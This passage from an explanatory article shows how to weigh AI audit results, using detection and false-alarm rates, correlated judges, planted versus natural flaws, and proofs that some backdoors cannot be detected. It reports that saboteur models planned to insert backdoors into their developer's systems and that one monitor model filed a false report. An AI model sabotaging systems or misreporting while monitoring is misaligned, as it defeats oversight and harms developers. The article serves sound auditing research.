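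Even then, the audit missed some evidence. The researchers later gave one saboteur the unfinished sentence "The next time I'm deployed", and it continued with a plan to put vulnerabilities and backdoors into Anthropic's systems. Agents in AuditBench often didn't use this text-completion trick.

The two benign models also made the test harder because both misbehaved more than Anthropic's public release of Sonnet 4.5. The researcher found one of them giving a false report while it was supposed to be monitoring another model. Average scores alone would have distinguished all three saboteurs from the public version, but they would have distinguished the two benign models too.

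## Working out how much an audit's verdict is worth

The researcher who picked out the saboteurs had five models to choose from, three of them bad. A hospital or software team usually has to decide about one model, and most of the models it receives are probably fine. An alarm from the same audit is then more likely to be false, and a clean result is more likely to be correct.

### Three rates

The detection rate is the share of flawed targets in which the auditor finds the flaw. The false-alarm rate per target is the share of clean targets in which it reports one. Precision per report is the share of all reported problems that are real.

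Suppose two auditors each examine ten flawed targets and ten clean ones. Auditor A reports one problem for every target and is right about the flawed ones. Auditor B reports nothing for the clean targets, but for each flawed target it reports the real flaw and nine imaginary ones.

| | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 100% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate per target | 100% | 0% |
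| Precision per report | 50% | 10% |

Auditor A can't help anyone decide whether to use a target, because it flags every one. Auditor B separates good targets from bad ones perfectly, but someone who tries to fix what it reports will waste nine attempts out of ten. Precision also depends on the mix of targets. With 90 clean targets instead of ten, Auditor A's precision would fall to 10%, while its other two rates would stay the same.

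A long list of problems doesn't necessarily mean the target is flawed. Liu and Yang's stroke auditor listed an average of 17.3 problems for clean models and 10.0 for flawed ones.

Some audits end without a verdict, which can make a false-alarm rate look better than it is. Bulut describes a test by Zeng and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra audited 103 public models that the researchers had left unedited. It flagged one and gave no verdict on the other 102. Claude Opus 5.5 had similar trouble clearing the healthy radiotherapy networks.

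### From a flag to a probability

In Bulut's update review, Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates (85.1%) and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%). The table applies these rates to 10,000 updates.

| | 1% of updates are bad | 10% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad updates flagged | 85 | 851 |
| Clean updates flagged | 217 | 197 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 28% | 81% |
| Bad updates cleared | 15 | 149 |
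| Clean updates cleared | 9,683 | 8,803 |
| Chance that a cleared update is bad | 0.15% | 1.7% |

If *b* is the share of targets that are flawed, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{bd}{bd+(1-b)f}, \qquad P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{no flag}) = \frac{b(1-d)}{b(1-d)+(1-b)(1-f)}$$

Working with odds is quicker. A flag multiplies the odds of a flaw in the target by *d*/*f*, about 39 here, and a clean verdict multiplies them by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*), about 0.15. Since *b* is usually unknown, it is best to calculate the result for its lowest and highest plausible values.

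The two rates are uncertain as well. Bulut calculates that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 4.07%, in which case a flag would be right only 17% of the time if 1% of updates were bad. Small tests leave much more room for error. If an auditor raises no false alarms on *n* clean controls, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If an audit raises no false alarms on five controls, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. At the same confidence, it takes 59 controls without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

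A clean verdict is evidence only about flaws that the auditor could have detected. When another language model had proposed the harmful changes, Astra flagged only 2 of 16 updates. The sample is small, but at that detection rate a clean verdict would lower the chance of such a flaw only from 1% to 0.9%, or from 10% to 9%.

### Asking the same auditor again

Repeating an audit shows how consistent the auditor is, but runs that tend to agree provide less evidence than their number suggests. If an auditor makes *n* runs in total, *m* on each target, the effective number is

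$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here *ρ* is the correlation between runs on the same target. It is 0 if those runs are no more alike than runs on different targets, and 1 if they always agree.

Liu and Yang's three runs on each flawed model always agreed, so their 72 runs are equivalent to 72 / (1 + 2 × 1) = 24 independent runs. The auditor succeeded 96% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. Treating all 72 runs as independent would have narrowed the interval to 88% to 99%. In AuditBench, the agent made 896 runs with each tool, 16 on each target. If runs on the same target had a correlation of 0.5, the 896 would be equivalent to about 105 independent runs.

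A second review by the same auditor may add very little. Bulut had Astra review 31 pages twice, and it gave each page the same verdict both times. When the brief changed to allow a redirect, Astra again flagged five of the seven clean updates it had flagged by mistake. If 1% of updates contain a backdoor, one flag raises the chance of a backdoor to 28%, and a second, independent flag would raise it to 94%. But if false alarms recur five times out of seven, the second flag raises it only to about 35%, even if every real backdoor is flagged again.

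Judging a target flawed whenever any run reports a flaw would be worse. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, gave small language models a hidden preference for owls or for the soft drink Fanta, then had auditing agents question each model in 30 separate sessions. In about a quarter of sessions, the agents reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy, which nobody had planted. If sessions were independent, the chance of at least one such report would be 76% after five sessions and over 99.9% after 30.

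Talaei and colleagues instead count how many sessions report the same preference. This filters out rare mistakes but not recurring ones. Before the researchers amplified the planted preferences, AuditBench's agent named the right one in only 13% of sessions for owls and 17% for Fanta, so the nuclear-energy bias could have been the most common answer. That bias appeared in reports on both kinds of model, which suggests that it came from the original model or from the auditors. Auditing the original model in the same way would show which reports to discount.

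### What counts as finding the flaw

Detection rates also depend on how closely a report has to match the planted flaw. For subgroups, Liu and Yang used the Jaccard index, which compares the patients in the report, *R*, with the patients the flaw affects, *F*:

$$J = \frac{|R \cap F|}{|R \cup F|}$$

Suppose a model underestimates the risk for 600 women over 75, and the auditor reports this problem for all 1,000 women over 65. Of the 1,000 women in either group, 600 are in both, so the index is 0.6 and the report passes Liu and Yang's threshold of 0.5. But 400 of the women in the report are unaffected, and a repair based on it would make their predictions wrong. If the auditor had instead reported all 1,300 women over 55, the index would be 0.46, and the report would count as a miss although it describes much the same problem.

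Under the rule for steps, a reported cut point also counts as a success if it is off by up to 10% of the range that covers the middle 98% of patients. If that range spans 50 years of age, the cut point can be off by five years.

Other researchers set stricter rules. Talaei and colleagues gave no credit for a report that the model "seems to like animals" when the planted preference was for owls. Bulut's script accepted a description only if it correctly identified the kind of change, its place and the new text, and cited a row of the page that contained that text.

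Allowing several guesses can greatly raise a success rate. If each guess has an independent 10% chance of being right, one guess succeeds 10% of the time and ten guesses succeed 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> = 65% of the time. AuditBench allows ten guesses, and its agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. Ten independent guesses with a 4.3% chance each would give the same rate. Real guesses aren't independent or equally good, so the agent's first guess was probably right more than 4.3% of the time, but the 35.5% still isn't comparable with the score of an auditor that gives a single answer.

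A simple control is to ask for a verdict without showing the auditor any evidence. Bulut did this 20 times, and Astra gave a 50% probability of a problem every time. If each estimate had been one percentage point higher, Astra would have flagged a problem all 20 times.

### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

Liu and Yang planted large flaws of three announced kinds. Natural flaws are often small and numerous, and people may disagree about whether they are flaws, as with the toxicity classifier that relied on insults.

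Telling an auditor that a flaw exists can distort both rates. Talaei and colleagues told the auditing agent Petri that the model had "a hidden preferential bias planted during fine-tuning". This helped Petri look for the right kind of flaw, but it may also have encouraged it to settle on an answer such as nuclear energy. A real auditor would have to allow for there being no flaw.

The auditor may also have seen the data before. The stroke trial is public and many researchers have analysed it, so Astra could have encountered its results. Liu and Yang point out that this matters more for the medical relationships that Astra proposed than for the planted flaws, which no publication described.

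An audit's results can depend as much on how researchers planted a flaw as on the flaw itself. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small language models to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each quirk appeared about equally often. Even so, four white-box techniques gave very different results depending on the training method.

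The most realistic method added the quirk to the data from one stage of the original model's training, so the model learned it along with everything else. Quirks added this way were often harder to find than quirks fine-tuned into the finished model. Quirks that models learned by imitating another model's answers were generally much harder still to find. These results support Minder and colleagues' warning that test models can make white-box tools look too good.

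Planting a flaw can also damage the model in ways that make the flaw harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published test models that follow a hidden rule when deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. The models' score for general conversation had fallen to 86% of the original model's. The researchers then taught the same rules to new copies with a gentler training method. The more a model's general abilities improved, the better the logit lens tended to become at revealing the rule. They also reviewed 11 earlier studies that used such models. All had measured how often the planted behaviour appeared, but none had fully measured whether the model could still hold an ordinary conversation.

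Sometimes training fails to instill the intended flaw, as in some of the smaller AuditBench models. Bulut trained 64 updates with hidden rules that another language model proposed, but only 29 learned their rule reliably enough to use.

A few audits have found natural flaws that people later confirmed. The clearest case is the invented user replies that Sheshadri and colleagues traced to training data. But such cases don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many flaws the auditor missed.

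Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many animals they haven't seen, and their method gives a rough answer here too. If one search finds *a* real items, another finds *b*, and *c* are on both lists, the total is about *ab*/*c*. In the stroke study, after a check on the training data, Astra had 19 distinct relationships that held in later patients and the regression scan had 22, with 16 on both lists. The estimated total is 19 × 22 / 16, or about 26, one more than the 25 they found between them. But the formula assumes that the searches are independent, and both probably find strong relationships more easily than weak ones. That would make them overlap more than independent searches would, so the true total is likely to be higher.

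### Mistakes that models share

Different models can also make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The three were worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges, by the same formula as for repeated runs. Ten less accurate judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, had an error correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent judges.

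If two judges are each wrong with probability *q*, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = q^2 + \rho\,q(1-q)$$

If two judges each have an error rate of *q* = 0.08 and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 0.64% of the time. With a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, this rises to 4.8%, so when one judge makes a mistake, the other confirms it about 60% of the time.

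Choosing a second judge from another company hardly helped. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models, but only 0.07 between a leading model and a weaker open one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, finds more overlap between models from the same developer. It also finds more overlap among accurate models, as does *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Adding weaker judges doesn't always help, though. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed group of eleven.

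These studies tested judges rather than auditors, but an auditor could also share errors with its target. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares specialised grading models with general language models, which is closer to an audit of a narrow system. The two kinds of model made correlated errors, and the general models repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors. Some of these may not be errors, because the human graders sometimes disagreed.

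Shared errors are hard to notice from the models' answers alone. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) finds some of them by counting contradictions that several models share, but models that are wrong in a consistent way produce no contradictions.

One precaution is to have the auditor do the target's task on labelled examples where the suspected cue is misleading. If the auditor makes the same mistakes as the target, its approval is worth little. A second opinion is most useful when it uses a different kind of evidence, such as a counterfactual edit or data on what happened to the patients.

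### Backdoors that no inspection can find

A dishonest supplier can hide a backdoor from even an excellent auditor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, if digital signatures are secure, anyone can add a backdoor to any classifier and no efficient auditor will be able to find it through queries. A person with the secret key can change the classifier's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. An auditor without the key has no computationally feasible way to find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original.

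Access to the weights doesn't always let an auditor detect a backdoor. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that, for two kinds of simple model built on random features, no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from a clean one, even with the weights and the training data. The supplier plants the backdoor by running the normal training procedure and tampering only with its random numbers. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

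*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this to some deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The backdoor lets the supplier alter any input substantially while hardly changing the network's output. The weights of networks with and without the backdoor are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart.

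These results concern deliberate tampering and don't imply that accidental shortcuts can hide in the same way. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a trigger can't have this kind of protection if it enters the model only through the labels of its training examples, because the attacker's training procedure must be able to learn the trigger rule from those labels. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore learn the rule too. But the defender needs examples that set off the backdoor, and may not have any. The proof is also about reconstructing the trigger rule, which is a different task from noticing that a backdoor exists.

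If nobody trusts the supplier, checking the training may be better than inspecting the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having the supplier prove that it ran an agreed procedure with random numbers it could not choose alone. This works when a customer is only buying computing power, but is much harder when the customer also relies on the supplier to design the training.

### A checklist for accepting an audit report

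| What to check | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| The report identifies the exact version of the target. | A retrained model may have learned a different rule. |
| The brief specifies which cues and changes are acceptable. | The auditor may condemn an intended change or approve an unintended one. |
| The auditor has found similar flaws in tests that didn't announce them. | A clean verdict means little for flaws the auditor can't detect. |
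| Those tests included enough clean controls, such as 59 with no false alarms to support a rate below 5%. | An auditor that accuses every target has a perfect detection rate. |
| The researchers verified that the planted flaws were present and the controls clean. | They may blame or credit the auditor wrongly. |
| The results count separate targets and include audits without a verdict. | Repeated runs and refusals can make an auditor look more reliable than it is. |
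| The report gives the matching rule and the number of guesses. | A vague description or a lucky guess may count as a success. |
| The auditor does much worse when it can't see the target. | It may be listing common faults. |
| A program tested each reported problem on the target and used control edits where needed. | The problem may be imaginary, trivial or a side effect of the edit. |
| Someone also ran a script for known kinds of flaw. | The general model may miss a flaw that a simple search would find. |
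| A different kind of evidence supports the verdict. | The auditor may share the target's mistakes, and so may a second language model. |
| The reader has worked out what the verdict means for plausible shares of flawed targets. | When flaws are rare, most flags may be wrong. |
| If the supplier isn't trustworthy, someone has verified the training. | No efficient inspection can find some deliberate backdoors. |
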